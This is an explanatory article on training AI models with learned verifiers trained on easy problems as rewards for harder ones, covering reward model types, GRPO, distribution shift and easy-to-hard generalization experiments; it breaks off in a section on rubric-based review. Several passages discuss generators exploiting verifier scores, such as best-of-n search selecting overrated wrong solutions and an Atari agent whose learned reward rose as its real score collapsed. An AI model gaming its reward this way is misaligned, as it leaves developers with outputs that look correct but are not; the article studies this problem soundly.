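# Learned verifiers as rewards for training AI models on problems harder than the verifier was trained on

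## What a learned verifier is and how its score becomes a reward

A learned verifier is a model trained to judge whether a solution to a problem is correct. It takes the problem and an attempted solution as text and returns a score, usually the probability that the solution is right. Developers can use the score to choose among another model's attempts or as the reward when training that model. The second use is of particular interest when no other reward is available.

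Much recent progress in AI reasoning has come from reinforcement learning, in which a model writes attempts at a problem, each attempt receives a reward, and an update makes the better-rewarded attempts more likely. In mathematics and programming, the reward mostly comes from checking attempts against a stored answer or a set of tests. Many hard problems have neither, and paying people to grade the attempts has limits. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes three: models produce more attempts than people can read, longer reasoning takes more work to check, and graders may need a model's help to find errors near the limit of expert ability. However, thousands of easier problems do have reliable answers.

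The proposal is to get from the easy problems to the hard ones in three steps:

1. Train a verifier on easy problems, for which people can supply correct labels.
2. Let a second model, the generator, attempt hard problems that come with no answer.
3. Reward the generator with the verifier's score, and update it.

In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) applied the scheme to MATH, a collection of 12,500 competition problems at five difficulty levels. They kept the solutions and answers for levels 1 to 3 but used only the questions from levels 4 and 5. Generators trained this way improved. Easy-to-hard generalization means a model's performance on hard problems when its labels came only from easy ones. The scheme depends on the verifier generalizing in this way, because nobody checks its verdicts in step 3.

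In weak-to-strong training, a related line of research, the hard problems have labels, but these are unreliable, typically because a weaker model produced them. Easy-to-hard training uses reliable labels that are available only for the easier problems.

Trained verifiers of this sort go back to OpenAI's *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021). The team collected 8,500 grade-school word problems, the GSM8K dataset, and fine-tuned a GPT-3 model, the generator, to solve them. The generator wrote 100 solutions to each training problem, and the team marked each solution by whether its final answer was right. They then trained a second model, the verifier, to predict the mark. On new problems, the generator wrote 100 solutions and the system returned the one the verifier scored highest. With a verifier, a model of 6 billion parameters slightly outperformed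 a model of 175 billion without one. But the test problems were no harder than the training problems, and the team did not use the scores to train the generator.

### Kinds of verifier

Cobbe and colleagues built an outcome reward model, which is trained on labels for whole solutions. In practice, each label records only whether the final answer is right. These labels are easy to produce when the correct answers are already known, but a few are wrong because a solution can reach the right number through bad reasoning and still count as correct.

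A process reward model is trained on whether each step of a solution is right. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) hired people to mark steps as positive, negative or neutral, up to the first mistake, which produced 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions. Other researchers estimate step labels without people, by having a model finish the solution many times from a given step and counting how often it reaches the known answer. This again requires a known answer, so it works only for the easy problems.

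Ranking solutions requires combining each solution's step scores into one number. Lightman and colleagues multiplied the scores, which gives the probability that every step is correct if the steps' errors are independent. Ten steps at 0.95 each give a product of 0.60, and twenty give 0.36, so multiplying lowers the scores of long solutions even when no single step looks suspicious. Sun and colleagues used the product in some experiments and the lowest step score in others. The choice probably matters more on hard problems, because their solutions tend to be longer.

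*VeriGate* (2026) describes the usual trade-off between outcome and process rewards. An outcome reward is hard to exploit if its checker is trustworthy, but it gives one number for a long piece of reasoning and doesn't show which steps helped. Process rewards supply that detail, but they come from a learned model with its own biases. Outcome rewards lose much of their advantage in the easy-to-hard scheme because there is no answer to compare against, so the outcome score also comes from a learned model.

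Verifiers also differ in how they produce a score. A discriminative verifier outputs the score directly, while a generative verifier writes out its reasoning and then answers yes or no, with the probability it assigns to "yes" serving as the score. *Generative Verifiers* (Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) compares the two on a word problem in which two streaming services cost $10 each, with a 20 per cent discount for buying both. The solution being checked treated $10 as the price of both services together, so it arrived at $8 instead of $16. The discriminative verifier scored it 0.999. The generative verifier worked out the price in writing, found the mismatch and scored it 0.0015. Zhang and colleagues chose this example to show their method at its best, so it doesn't indicate how often the two verifiers disagree. A generative verifier can also sample its reasoning several times and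 average the scores (they used 32 samples), which takes more computation but reduces the effect of an occasional bad argument.

### Whether the verifier is shown the answer

The distinction most likely to mislead readers of the research is between reference-based and reference-free verifiers. Both receive the problem and a solution, but a reference-based verifier also receives the known right answer and judges whether the solution matches it. Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *VerifyBench*, write the two as R(q, gt, r) and R(q, r), where q is the question, r the response and gt the "ground truth", or right answer. The easy-to-hard scheme needs a reference-free verifier because the hard problems have no gt.

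A verifier that is given the correct answer mostly has to compare two expressions, so the difficulty of the problem hardly affects its task. If the answer to a hard competition problem is 14, checking that a solution ends in 14 is no harder than it would be for an addition problem. Without the answer, the verifier has to follow the solution's reasoning or solve the problem itself.

Yan and colleagues measured how much more accurately models judge responses when they are given the correct answer. Their test set has 1,000 questions, each with one correct and one incorrect response according to human annotators, so guessing scores 50 per cent. Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, judged 95.8 per cent of responses correctly when its prompt included the answer and 78.9 per cent when it did not, so its error rate rose about fivefold, from about 4 to about 21 per cent. Eleven of the twelve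 models they compared were less accurate without the answer, by 6 to 19 percentage points. The exception was so small that it did worse than guessing even with the answer. These were general-purpose models following a prompt, without training as verifiers, so a specialised verifier might lose less accuracy. The questions were not selected for difficulty, and the loss could be larger on really hard ones.

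Even the comparison can go wrong. Zhao, Shi and Shi (2026) point out in *AutoVerifier* that whether 1 + 3.14 matches 1 + π depends on what the question asked for. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) found that hand-written matching rules rejected about 14 per cent of correct responses in their tests. They also found that a verifier's accuracy on a fixed test set is a poor guide to how it behaves as a reward.

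Many papers on verifiers in reinforcement learning study reference-based verifiers, which are given the right answer. The accuracy figures in these papers do not carry over to the easy-to-hard scheme, but the failures they report seem more likely to. If a generator can exploit a verifier that has the right answer, it can plausibly exploit one that doesn't, though each case needs its own test.

A single accuracy figure also doesn't show how often the verifier accepts wrong solutions versus rejecting correct ones. The true positive rate is the share of correct solutions that the verifier accepts, and the false positive rate is the share of wrong solutions that it accepts. When nearly every attempt at a problem is wrong, even a modest false positive rate can mean that most accepted solutions are wrong.

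### From score to reward

The simplest way to use a verifier's score is best-of-n, in which the generator writes n solutions and the system keeps the one the verifier scores highest. The generator does not change, but choosing the top score from thousands of solutions can still pick out the verifier's worst mistakes. In Cobbe and colleagues' experiments, accuracy rose as n grew to 400 and then began to fall, which they attributed to the search finding wrong solutions that happened to score well.

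Weighted voting is less sensitive than best-of-n to a single overrated solution. The system groups the solutions by final answer, adds up the scores in each group and returns the answer with the largest total. Suppose one solution arrives at 12 with a score of 0.95, and three arrive at 15 with scores of 0.6 each. Best-of-n returns 12, but weighted voting returns 15 because its total is 1.8, compared with 0.95 for 12. The method only works when answers can be grouped, which rules out proofs and most open-ended work.

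Reinforcement learning puts the most optimization pressure on the verifier because it changes the generator in response to the score. Best-of-n can select a solution that the verifier overrates only if the generator happens to produce one. When such a solution appears during reinforcement learning, the update makes it more likely on the next attempt, and this repeats throughout training.

A common algorithm for this is group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. ("Policy" is the reinforcement-learning word for the generator.) For each problem the generator writes a group of G solutions, and the verifier scores each of them. The algorithm then computes an advantage for every solution:

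$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Here r_i is the reward of solution i, which in this scheme is the verifier's score, and A_i is the resulting advantage. The mean and standard deviation (std) are taken over the G rewards in the group. Training makes every token (a word or piece of a word) in a solution more likely in future if the advantage is positive, and less likely if it is negative. With a process reward model, the algorithm instead normalises the step scores across the group, and each token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores of the steps that end at or after it. To limit how much the generator changes, the algorithm caps how much a single update can gain from changing a token's probability and penalises drift away from an earlier copy of the generator.

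Because the advantage is relative, it depends only on the differences between the verifier's scores within a group. Scoring every solution to a problem 0.2 too high therefore does no damage, but the model learns nothing from a problem if all its solutions get the same score.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that dividing by the standard deviation enlarges the advantages on problems where almost all attempts get the same verdict. Suppose a verifier scores each solution 1 or 0 in a group of 64, the size used for *DeepSeekMath*. If it accepts half of them, each accepted solution has an advantage of 1. If it accepts only one, that solution has an advantage of about 7.9. On a hard problem, a lone accepted solution may be the generator's first success or the verifier's mistake, and it gets the same large advantage either way.

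### Three kinds of shift

A model is most reliable on inputs that resemble its training data. Researchers call other inputs out-of-distribution, and a verifier in the easy-to-hard scheme can receive them in three ways.

The scheme is meant to handle a shift to problems harder than those the verifier was trained on. Zhang and colleagues give a small example of this shift. They trained verifiers only on grade-school problems, then had them score a solution to a competition problem that contained an algebra error. The discriminative verifier gave the wrong solution 0.827. The generative verifier found the error but still gave 0.438, a much less decisive score than the 0.0015 it gave on the streaming problem.

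A verifier trained on mathematics may have to judge physics. Lightman and colleagues trained a process reward model on step labels for competition mathematics, then tested it on recent American school exams. When it chose among 100 solutions per question, it scored 86.7 per cent in physics and 80.0 per cent in chemistry, against 82.2 and 71.7 per cent for a majority vote. Its lead was two questions out of 45 in physics and five out of 60 in chemistry. These results suggest that the verifier still works in subjects close to mathematics, but they support little beyond that.

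**New kinds of solution.** As the generator learns, it writes differently, so the verifier ends up judging solutions unlike any in its training data, even if the problems never change. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) calls this "response shift" and distinguishes it from "prompt shift". *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (2023) also measures the effects of unfamiliar prompts and unfamiliar responses separately. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) asks for reward models that stay accurate in situations the agent has never visited. It shows an Atari player whose score from a frozen reward model climbed while its real score collapsed, even though the game stayed the same.

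The shifts can also occur together, since the same generator tends to write longer and stranger solutions to harder problems, but they require different tests. Best-of-n with a fixed generator can show whether a verifier works on harder problems or new subjects. Most of the early evidence comes from tests of this kind, and Lightman and colleagues deliberately left their generator untrained. Such tests can't show how the verifier will score solutions that the generator hasn't yet learned to write. Checking that requires on-policy data, meaning solutions sampled from the current generator, and the results go out of date as training continues. In 2024, *DeepSeekMath* had already described a variant of GRPO that addresses this by repeatedly retraining the reward model on the generator's latest solutions.

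## Why judging solutions might carry over to harder problems

A verifier trained on easy problems might still work on hard ones for two main reasons. Checking a solution is often easier than finding one, so a verifier might be able to judge solutions to problems that the generator can rarely solve. A long, hard solution may also consist of short, familiar steps, each of which the verifier can already judge. Sun and colleagues gave both reasons for trying this approach, but each holds only for some kinds of problem.

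### Checking compared with solving

Finding a Hamiltonian cycle is the standard example of a task that is hard to solve but easy to check. A Hamiltonian cycle is a route through a network of points that visits every point once and returns to its start. Checking a proposed route takes one pass through its points, to confirm that each appears once and that a link joins it to the next. Twenty points allow about 60 million billion possible routes. There are better ways to find a valid one than trying them all, but nobody knows a method that is fast on every large network. *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* (2025) proves that for some text generation tasks, too, a program can check an output quickly but producing a valid one is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as finding a Hamiltonian cycle.

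A verifier can always be used as a slow generator by proposing candidates and testing each one until one passes. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) therefore describes the gap between generating and verifying as the amount of search needed. It adds that outside domains where answers can be checked exactly, the verifier only estimates quality, so selecting the candidates it scores highest raises the average quality without guaranteeing a correct result.

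A Hamiltonian cycle is easy to check because the route contains everything the checker needs, but a proof in ordinary mathematical prose often leaves out steps. To judge a line such as "clearly, the sequence converges", a reader has to supply the missing argument or find a counterexample, and either may take as much skill as writing the proof. A bare final answer, such as 14, is even harder to judge because it comes with no reasoning to check. Software can check proofs written in a formal language, but *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2025) notes that even translating the problem statement into such a language can be difficult.

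The gap may also be small or absent for questions of fact. *The Future of Facts* (2026) cites an experiment in which Qwen-2 showed no gap on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions. It also cites other work in which models generated answers better than they verified them. The paper attributes the Qwen-2 result to the facts being well covered rather than to a general absence of the gap.

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, measured how verification accuracy changes with problem difficulty. They had 15 general-purpose models generate solutions and judge them without a reference answer, on about 4,400 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and logical reasoning. They rated each problem's difficulty by how often the models solved it, with 64 attempts per model. As problems got harder, the verifiers rejected a larger share of correct solutions, but the share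 of wrong solutions they rejected showed no consistent trend. One likely cause is that a verifier works the problem itself, gets it wrong, and rejects a correct solution because its answer is different.

Two other results are less encouraging for reinforcement learning. First, wrong solutions from strong generators were harder to detect than wrong solutions from weak ones, and reinforcement learning is meant to make the generator stronger. Second, verifiers that solved more problems generally judged better, but the relationship was steady only at medium difficulty. On the easiest and hardest problems, Zhou and colleagues found cases where filtering solutions with GPT-4o helped no more than filtering with the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B, and neither helped much. These models had no special training as verifiers, and newer ones are far more capable, so the exact rates are probably out of date.

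### Judging what a model cannot write

If a verifier could already solve the hard problems, developers could use its answers as labels and skip most of the scheme, so the scheme is mainly useful when a verifier can recognise correct solutions it couldn't have written. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied this ability in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, using a type of reward model that seems especially unlikely to have it.

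An explicit reward model computes its score from a language model's internal representation of the problem and solution, through a small added layer. An implicit reward model has no added layer. Its reward comes from the probabilities that the language model assigns to the text:

$$r(x, y) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here x is the problem, y is the solution, π is the trained model, π_ref is usually the same model before training, and β is a positive constant. The reward is high when training has made the solution more probable. This seems to mean that an implicit reward model must learn to write correct solutions in order to recognise them. Earlier researchers suggested that this is why implicit reward models often do worse than explicit ones.

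To test the idea, Razin and colleagues defined a verifier with margin δ as a reward model that satisfies

$$r(x, y^+) \ge r(x, y^-) + \delta$$

for every problem x in the task, every correct solution y⁺ and every incorrect one y⁻, with δ greater than zero. This is a very demanding standard. A generator could not exploit such a verifier on those problems, because no wrong solution would ever outscore a right one.

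They then proved that an implicit reward model can meet the standard even if its probability of writing a correct solution has grown by a factor of at most exp(δ/β). Multiplying the reference model's probability of every correct solution by exp(δ/β), then rescaling so that the probabilities sum to one, gives every correct solution a reward exactly δ above every wrong one. If δ is twice β, the factor is about 7.4. A model that used to write a correct solution once in a billion attempts would then do so at most about seven times in a billion, yet be a perfect verifier. The theorem shows that such a model can exist, but not whether ordinary training finds it.

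Researchers trained implicit and explicit reward models, both based on the small open language model Pythia-1B, on pairs of routes through a network, where only one route in each pair was a Hamiltonian cycle. On unseen networks, the implicit model preferred the correct route 99.3 per cent of the time and the explicit model 98.0 per cent. But when asked to generate Hamiltonian cycles, the implicit model didn't produce a single correct one, even for the networks in its training set. This is good evidence that a model can learn to judge solutions without learning to produce them. It is weaker evidence that judging carries over from easy to hard problems, because the reported accuracy doesn't separate small networks from large ones.

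Razin and colleagues instead attribute the weakness of implicit reward models to their reliance on the exact words in a solution. When training raises the score of one response, an explicit reward model also tends to raise the scores of responses with similar internal representations, which often have similar meanings. In an implicit reward model, the effect depends on which tokens the responses share, so a paraphrase can lose reward. In one test, the team trained both types to prefer responses that agreed with a statement over those that disagreed. Both were perfect on the original wording. On paraphrases, the explicit models were still perfect, but the implicit ones chose correctly only about 2 per cent of the time, far worse than guessing.

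The same difference appeared in mathematics. After training on one set of mathematical solutions, explicit models scored 98.8 per cent on another set and implicit models scored 51.5 per cent, where guessing scores 50. Explicit models are therefore the safer choice when a generator changes its wording. But both types of model scored only 51 or 52 per cent on chat and code after training on mathematics. When the team trained on chat instead, the implicit models did better on mathematics and code, scoring 72 per cent against the explicit models' 62. So a model that resists rewording won't necessarily transfer to a new subject, and neither result measures transfer to harder problems.

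### Long solutions as chains of familiar steps

The other argument for transfer is that harder problems may just need more steps of the same kind. A competition problem may need twenty lines of algebra where a school exercise needs five, but each line may still expand a bracket, substitute a value or divide both sides by something. A process reward model that has learned to judge these steps can judge the twenty lines one at a time, without having to assess the whole solution at once.

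A verifier can reliably judge solutions to harder problems only if their steps resemble those it was trained on. Some problems are hard because they need a concept that easy problems never use. A verifier trained on school algebra has no basis for judging a step that applies a theorem about prime numbers that its training didn't cover. It might reject the step for being unlike its training examples, or accept it for resembling the confident statements in correct solutions.

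A solution can also fail even though every step is valid. It may prove the claim for even numbers but not for odd ones, or derive a series of true equations that don't prove the claim. A verifier that judges steps individually can still give every step full marks. Balcan and colleagues make the same point about their formal model, in which a verifier checks whether each step follows from the earlier ones. The basic definition doesn't require the verifier to check that the reasoning completes the proof.

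If the verifier must also judge strategy, checking a solution can stop being easier than finding one. Suppose a problem has one approved solution, and the verifier accepts a partial solution only if the approved one begins with it. A generator with no mathematical skill could then find the whole solution by trying possible next steps until the verifier accepted one, and repeating this at each point. With 50 possible steps at each point and a solution of 20 steps, it would need at most 1,000 attempts. Balcan and colleagues use this argument to show that verifying in this strong sense is equivalent to generating when the number of possible next steps is small.

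The equivalence does not hold if the verifier judges only finished solutions. One example is a logical formula that exactly one combination of true and false values satisfies. Checking a proposed combination is quick, but under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no efficient method can find the satisfying combination for all such formulas. Feedback on strategy is therefore more useful to a generator than a judgment of the finished solution, but harder for a verifier to supply.

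Even with familiar steps and a sound strategy, accuracy falls with length. Suppose a verifier judges 98 per cent of steps correctly and its errors are independent. It then gets through a five-step solution without a mistake 90 per cent of the time, but it gets through a 20-step solution only 67 per cent of the time:

$$0.98^{20} \approx 0.67$$

If a verifier judges each step correctly 98 per cent of the time and its errors are independent, it will judge every step of a 60-step solution correctly only about 30 per cent of the time. To reach 90 per cent on 20-step solutions, it would have to judge about 99.5 per cent of steps correctly. Per-step accuracy that looks excellent on easy problems can therefore be inadequate on hard problems with longer solutions, even if the individual steps are no harder.

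These mistakes fall mostly on correct solutions. If one rejected step is enough to reject a solution, the verifier has 20 chances to wrongly reject a correct 20-step solution, whereas it needs to catch only one error to reject a wrong one. Zhou and colleagues' verifiers also accepted fewer correct solutions to harder problems, but they judged whole solutions, so the cause may have been different. A verifier's mistakes are unlikely to be independent. If it misreads a piece of notation, it may misjudge every step that uses it. When mistakes cluster this way, more solutions are judged without any mistakes, but the remaining failures are consistent, so sampling the verifier's judgement again would do little to correct them.

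### Formal guarantees for learned verifiers

Balcan and colleagues also asked how many training examples a verifier needs to guarantee its accuracy on new solutions. They used the framework of probably approximately correct learning, in which training succeeds if, with high probability, the trained verifier has a small error rate. The framework assumes that training and test examples come from the same probability distribution, which isn't true in easy-to-hard training because the verifier judges solutions to harder problems than those it was trained on.

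Their weakest kind, a simple verifier, learns from solutions with the first faulty step marked. Suppose the learner has a finite set H of candidate verifiers, one of which is perfect. It can choose any candidate that makes no mistake on the training examples, and with probability at least 1 − δ that candidate will have an error rate of at most ε if the number of examples is at least

$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\left(\ln |H| + \ln \frac{1}{\delta}\right)$$

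(Here δ is the probability of failure, not the margin above.) With a million candidates, an error rate of 5 per cent and a 1 per cent chance of failure, about 370 solutions are enough. The requirement grows slowly with the number of candidates, but neural networks allow vastly more than a million, so this figure is no guide to how much data a real verifier needs. For infinite sets of candidates, the bound grows with the logarithm of the maximum solution length, so going from 10 steps to 1,000 only triples the part that depends on length. This is consistent with the decay calculated above, because the bound assumes that the verifier's training distribution already includes the long solutions.

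The guarantee covers only solutions that resemble the training ones. Balcan and colleagues point out that the verifier's own feedback can break this condition. When a generator replaces a step that the verifier marked as faulty, the new solution no longer comes from the training distribution. They therefore define a trustable verifier, which for most problems must reject every faulty solution, however unusual. To train one, they assume access to correct solutions from a trusted source and, for part of their analysis, a finite number of possible reasoning steps.

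If each problem has only a few correct solutions and the learner sees all of them, the number of training problems needed still grows only with the logarithm of |H|. If there are many correct solutions and the learner sees one at random, the number needed can grow in proportion to |H|. With the million candidates in the example, the first case takes hundreds of problems and the second can take something like a million or more.

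Trustable verifiers address the shift that occurs when a generator starts writing new kinds of solution, but their full guarantee still applies only to problems drawn from D. If D contains only easy problems, there is no guarantee that the verifier will accept correct solutions to hard ones. One of the team's algorithms is a partial exception. It keeps every candidate verifier that accepts all the correct training solutions, and accepts a new solution only if all of those candidates do. If at least one candidate is perfect on every problem, easy or hard, the algorithm never accepts a faulty solution. However, it may reject every correct solution to the hard problems.

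One of their examples shows when a verifier's judgment carries over to harder problems. Suppose that each reasoning step is one of n axioms and that each candidate verifier accepts some subset of the axioms. After training, the combined verifier accepts only the axioms that appeared in correct solutions. It therefore judges solutions to hard problems perfectly if they use the same axioms in longer chains, but it rejects any correct solution that needs a new axiom. At least in this simple model, transfer depends on whether the easy problems contain every kind of step that the hard ones need, and the length of the solution doesn't matter.

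### How far generators carry over

Generators offer a useful comparison, because researchers have tested more directly how far they generalize from easy training data. An influential early result was favourable. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, compared models on hard questions after giving them easy examples, hard examples or none. They measured how much of the benefit of hard data the easy data supplied:

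$$\text{Supervision gap recovered} = \frac{\text{Easy} - \text{Unsupervised}}{\text{Hard} - \text{Unsupervised}}$$

Each term is accuracy on the hard questions. If a model scores 50 per cent with no examples, 57 with easy ones and 60 with hard ones, the easy data recover 70 per cent of the gap. Across science questions, general-knowledge trivia and school mathematics, easy data usually recovered between 70 and 100 per cent of the gap. Most of the main results used Llama-2-70b, often with only eight or ten examples in the prompt.

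Hase and colleagues concluded that easy examples draw out knowledge the model already has, rather than teaching it new skills. They also showed that easy data can be the better choice when hard labels are less reliable. In one test, models did better on hard questions after training on easy questions than on hard ones when 10 per cent of the easy labels and 20 per cent of the hard labels were wrong. But easy data helped less as the difference in difficulty grew. On college science questions, eighth-grade examples recovered 74 per cent of the gap and third-grade examples 57 per cent. They could not rule out that the models had seen some of the test questions during their original training.

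In November 2025, Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, reported much weaker transfer. They took the results of more than 4,000 language models on each of six sets of questions and estimated difficulty with item response theory, a method from educational testing. It gives each model an ability a and each question a difficulty d, chosen to fit the observed answers, so that the probability of a correct answer is

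$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a-d)}}$$

A model whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50 per cent chance of answering it correctly. The researchers then sorted each set of questions into ten equal groups by difficulty, trained models on one group at a time and tested them on the others. Transfer was strongest between neighbouring groups and weakened with distance. On MMLU-Pro, a set of college-level questions, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on the easiest group did well on nearby groups, but its performance deteriorated from about the middle of the range. Some models did worse on distant groups than they had before training.

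Part of the disagreement comes from different definitions of "hard". Hase and colleagues relied mainly on human measures, such as school grade, expert ratings and the number of reasoning steps. Kordi and colleagues found that such measures correlate poorly with how difficult questions are for models. On the MATH problems, answer length has a correlation of 0.56, the strongest they report, and the number of reasoning steps has a correlation of −0.08. A "hard" group chosen by human standards can therefore contain many questions that are easy for a model, which makes transfer look better than it is. Kordi and colleagues also tested wider differences in difficulty by using ten groups instead of two or three.

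The tasks and comparisons differ as well. Hase and colleagues used four datasets, two of them multiple-choice, and asked whether easy data are nearly as good as hard data. Kordi and colleagues used six, including sets of long reasoning puzzles, and asked whether training improves on no training. Easy data can be as good as hard data on a dataset where no training data help much. On ARC, a set of school science questions, for example, Hase and colleagues found no difference between easy and hard examples in the prompt, and Kordi and colleagues found almost no gain from training on any group.

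The starting models probably matter too. Llama-2-70b was a base model that had not been trained to follow instructions, so a few examples of any difficulty could draw out a lot of unused ability. Kordi and colleagues started with instruction-tuned models, which had less unused ability, and retrained all their parameters on problems of a single difficulty level. Their results therefore seem to be better evidence of whether a model learns something from easy problems that it can use on much harder ones.

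Kordi and colleagues suggest that Sun and colleagues also overestimated transfer. But Kordi and colleagues trained only generators, and Sun and colleagues' central claim is that verifiers transfer further than generators do. Their criticism of human difficulty ratings applies more directly, because the MATH levels that separate easy from hard in Sun and colleagues' experiments are human ratings. A verifier trained on levels 1 to 3 may therefore already have seen many problems that models find hard.

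## Experiments with verifiers trained only on easy problems

In 2024, Sun and colleagues published what is still the most complete test of the easy-to-hard approach. They trained verifiers on easy mathematics problems, then used them to select among a generator's solutions to harder problems and to reward the generator during training. Selecting solutions this way worked well. Training also improved the generator, but mostly on easy problems, and the experiment doesn't establish that the verifier caused the small improvement on hard ones.

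They tested on the same 500 MATH problems as Lightman and colleagues and set aside another 500 for validation, leaving 11,500 for training. Every generator and verifier started from Llemma, an open language model for mathematics with versions of 7 billion and 34 billion parameters. The generators first learned by imitating solutions to the easy problems, those at levels 1 to 3.

Many of the experiments used PRM800K, a dataset from Lightman and colleagues in which people labeled the steps of solutions written by a version of GPT-4. Others used MetaMath, a set of solutions written by ChatGPT, with automatically estimated step labels from the Math-Shepherd dataset. The team trained outcome reward models, process reward models and a combined type that learns from both outcome labels and step labels. The combined model scores every step and then the final answer. With PRM800K, it was better at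 choosing solutions than either of the other two types.

### Choosing among solutions to harder problems

In the selection tests, the generator wrote up to 1,024 solutions to each problem. A majority vote among their answers needs no verifier, so a verifier is useful only if it beats that vote. The table gives the percentage of level 4 and 5 problems solved with 1,024 solutions and the combined verifier, using PRM800K.

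| Generator | Verifier | Majority vote | Weighted vote | Best-of-n |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 billion | 7 billion | 19.2 | 24.1 | 19.9 |
| 7 billion | 34 billion | 19.2 | 27.8 | 26.0 |
| 34 billion | 7 billion | 26.4 | 30.7 | 24.4 |
| 34 billion | 34 billion | 26.4 | 32.6 | 27.0 |

Weighted voting beat the majority vote in all four pairings, by 4 to 9 percentage points. This is good evidence that a verifier trained without labels above level 3 can still distinguish better solutions from worse ones at levels 4 and 5.

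Sun and colleagues conclude that verifiers generalize from easy to hard problems better than generators do, because weighted voting had a larger advantage over majority voting on hard problems. The advantage was clearly larger only in relative terms. With both models at 7 billion parameters, the verifier added 4.9 points on hard problems and 6.4 on easy ones. Majority voting scored much lower on the hard problems, so the gain there was 26 per cent of its score, against 11 per cent on the easy ones.

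The selection tests also lack a verifier trained on all five levels, so they don't measure how much accuracy is lost without the hard labels. The team did run that comparison for generators, and leaving out the hard labels did not lower accuracy. On hard problems, a 7-billion-parameter generator that had imitated only easy PRM800K solutions scored 12.2 per cent, compared with 9.9 per cent for one that had imitated solutions from every level.

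Best-of-n did much worse than weighted voting. When the small verifier was used to choose among the large generator's solutions, best-of-n did worse than a majority vote. An ordinary process reward model did even worse. With both models at 7 billion parameters, its top-scored solution was right on 15.7 per cent of hard problems, compared with 19.2 per cent for the majority vote. The team suspect that the search found solutions that the verifier scores too highly, which is how Cobbe and colleagues explained their results at large n.

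One of their examples shows why voting is more forgiving. A level 5 problem asks for the length of a hallway that a robot crosses in 90 seconds, given that it takes 2.5 hours to travel a kilometre. The correct answer, 10 metres, was reached by 99 solutions. Another 139 gave 36, and the one that Sun and colleagues print got there by mixing hours with seconds. The verifier's scores added up to 23.7 for the answer 10 and 11.3 for the answer 36, so weighted voting chose 10 where a simple majority vote would have chosen 36. The correct solutions averaged only about 0.24 each, but that was enough because the verifier scored the wrong ones even lower.

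The combined verifier transferred best in algebra, intermediate algebra and precalculus, and worst in counting and probability. This pattern would make sense if transfer depends on familiar steps, because a counting problem can require setting up the right cases, which differ from problem to problem.

The team also tried selection in programming, using 500 problems from a collection called APPS. They trained outcome reward models only on introductory problems, then had them choose among programs for interview and competition problems. A program counted as correct if it passed every test. With a 34-billion-parameter version of Code Llama, a language model for programming, the generator's single most likely answer solved 18 of the 300 interview problems (6.0 per cent), and best-of-16 solved 32 (10.7 per cent). On the 100 competition problems, the number solved rose from one to three, which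 is too few to support a conclusion.

Those figures have an upper limit, since a verifier can't choose a correct program if the generator hasn't written one. At least one of 16 programs was correct for 18.3 per cent of interview problems and 8 per cent of competition problems. The verifier therefore chose a correct program for a bit more than half of the interview problems that had one, and about three in eight of the competition problems that had one.

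### A verifier trained on grade-school problems

Zhang and colleagues tested transfer across a wider gap, from grade-school word problems to competition mathematics. They trained their generative verifier, a 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, only on GSM8K.

The team had another model, Gemini 1.0 Pro, write the checks of solutions used to train the verifier. Simply keeping the checks that reach the correct verdict works poorly, because a model that guesses yes or no is right half the time, whatever reasoning it gives. So the team first showed Gemini a reference solution that reached the right answer, which made errors easier to find, and then kept the checks with correct verdicts. They left the reference solution out when training the verifier, so it learned to judge without one.

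On the 500 MATH test problems, a fixed generator solved 28 per cent by itself and 44.6 per cent when the generative verifier chose the best of 32 solutions. This also beat majority voting, which most of the best-of-n results in the table above barely beat. A discriminative verifier with the same grade-school training needed 6.4 times as many solutions to match the generative one. The 44.6 per cent covers all five MATH levels, some of which may be little harder than GSM8K, but the generative verifier beat the discriminative one at every level.

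The same verifiers helped on university mathematics. On abstract algebra questions, the generator's accuracy was 37.9 per cent with one attempt, 50 per cent with the discriminative verifier and 53.5 per cent with the generative one. On college mathematics, the figures were 47.6, 53 and 56.1 per cent. Most of the gain on abstract algebra therefore came from using any trained verifier, and the generative verifier's written reasoning added another 3.5 points.

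Another experiment by Zhang and colleagues varied the length of the reasoning but not its content. They trained small verifiers on two tasks, sorting a list of words and joining the last letters of several words, using lists of two to four words, and tested them on lists of five and six. Accuracy rose from 5 per cent to 45.3 per cent, nearly as high as if the verifier had recognised a correct solution every time one was available. This is about the cleanest evidence that a verifier can follow longer chains of familiar steps, but the conditions were favourable, because a program had written perfect training explanations and the longer lists needed no new kind of step.

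None of these tests changed the generator. The rise from 28 to 44.6 per cent came from how its answers were selected, not from the generator learning to solve more problems. The team left the use of their verifiers in reinforcement learning to future work.

### Rubrics from easy data-science tasks

A verifier can also help at test time by commenting on unfinished work. *ADAPRA* (Naik, Chari and colleagues, 2026) does this for agents that enter data-science competitions. It learned a list of written criteria, or rubrics, from easy tasks, without retraining the reviewing model, Claude Sonnet 4.6.

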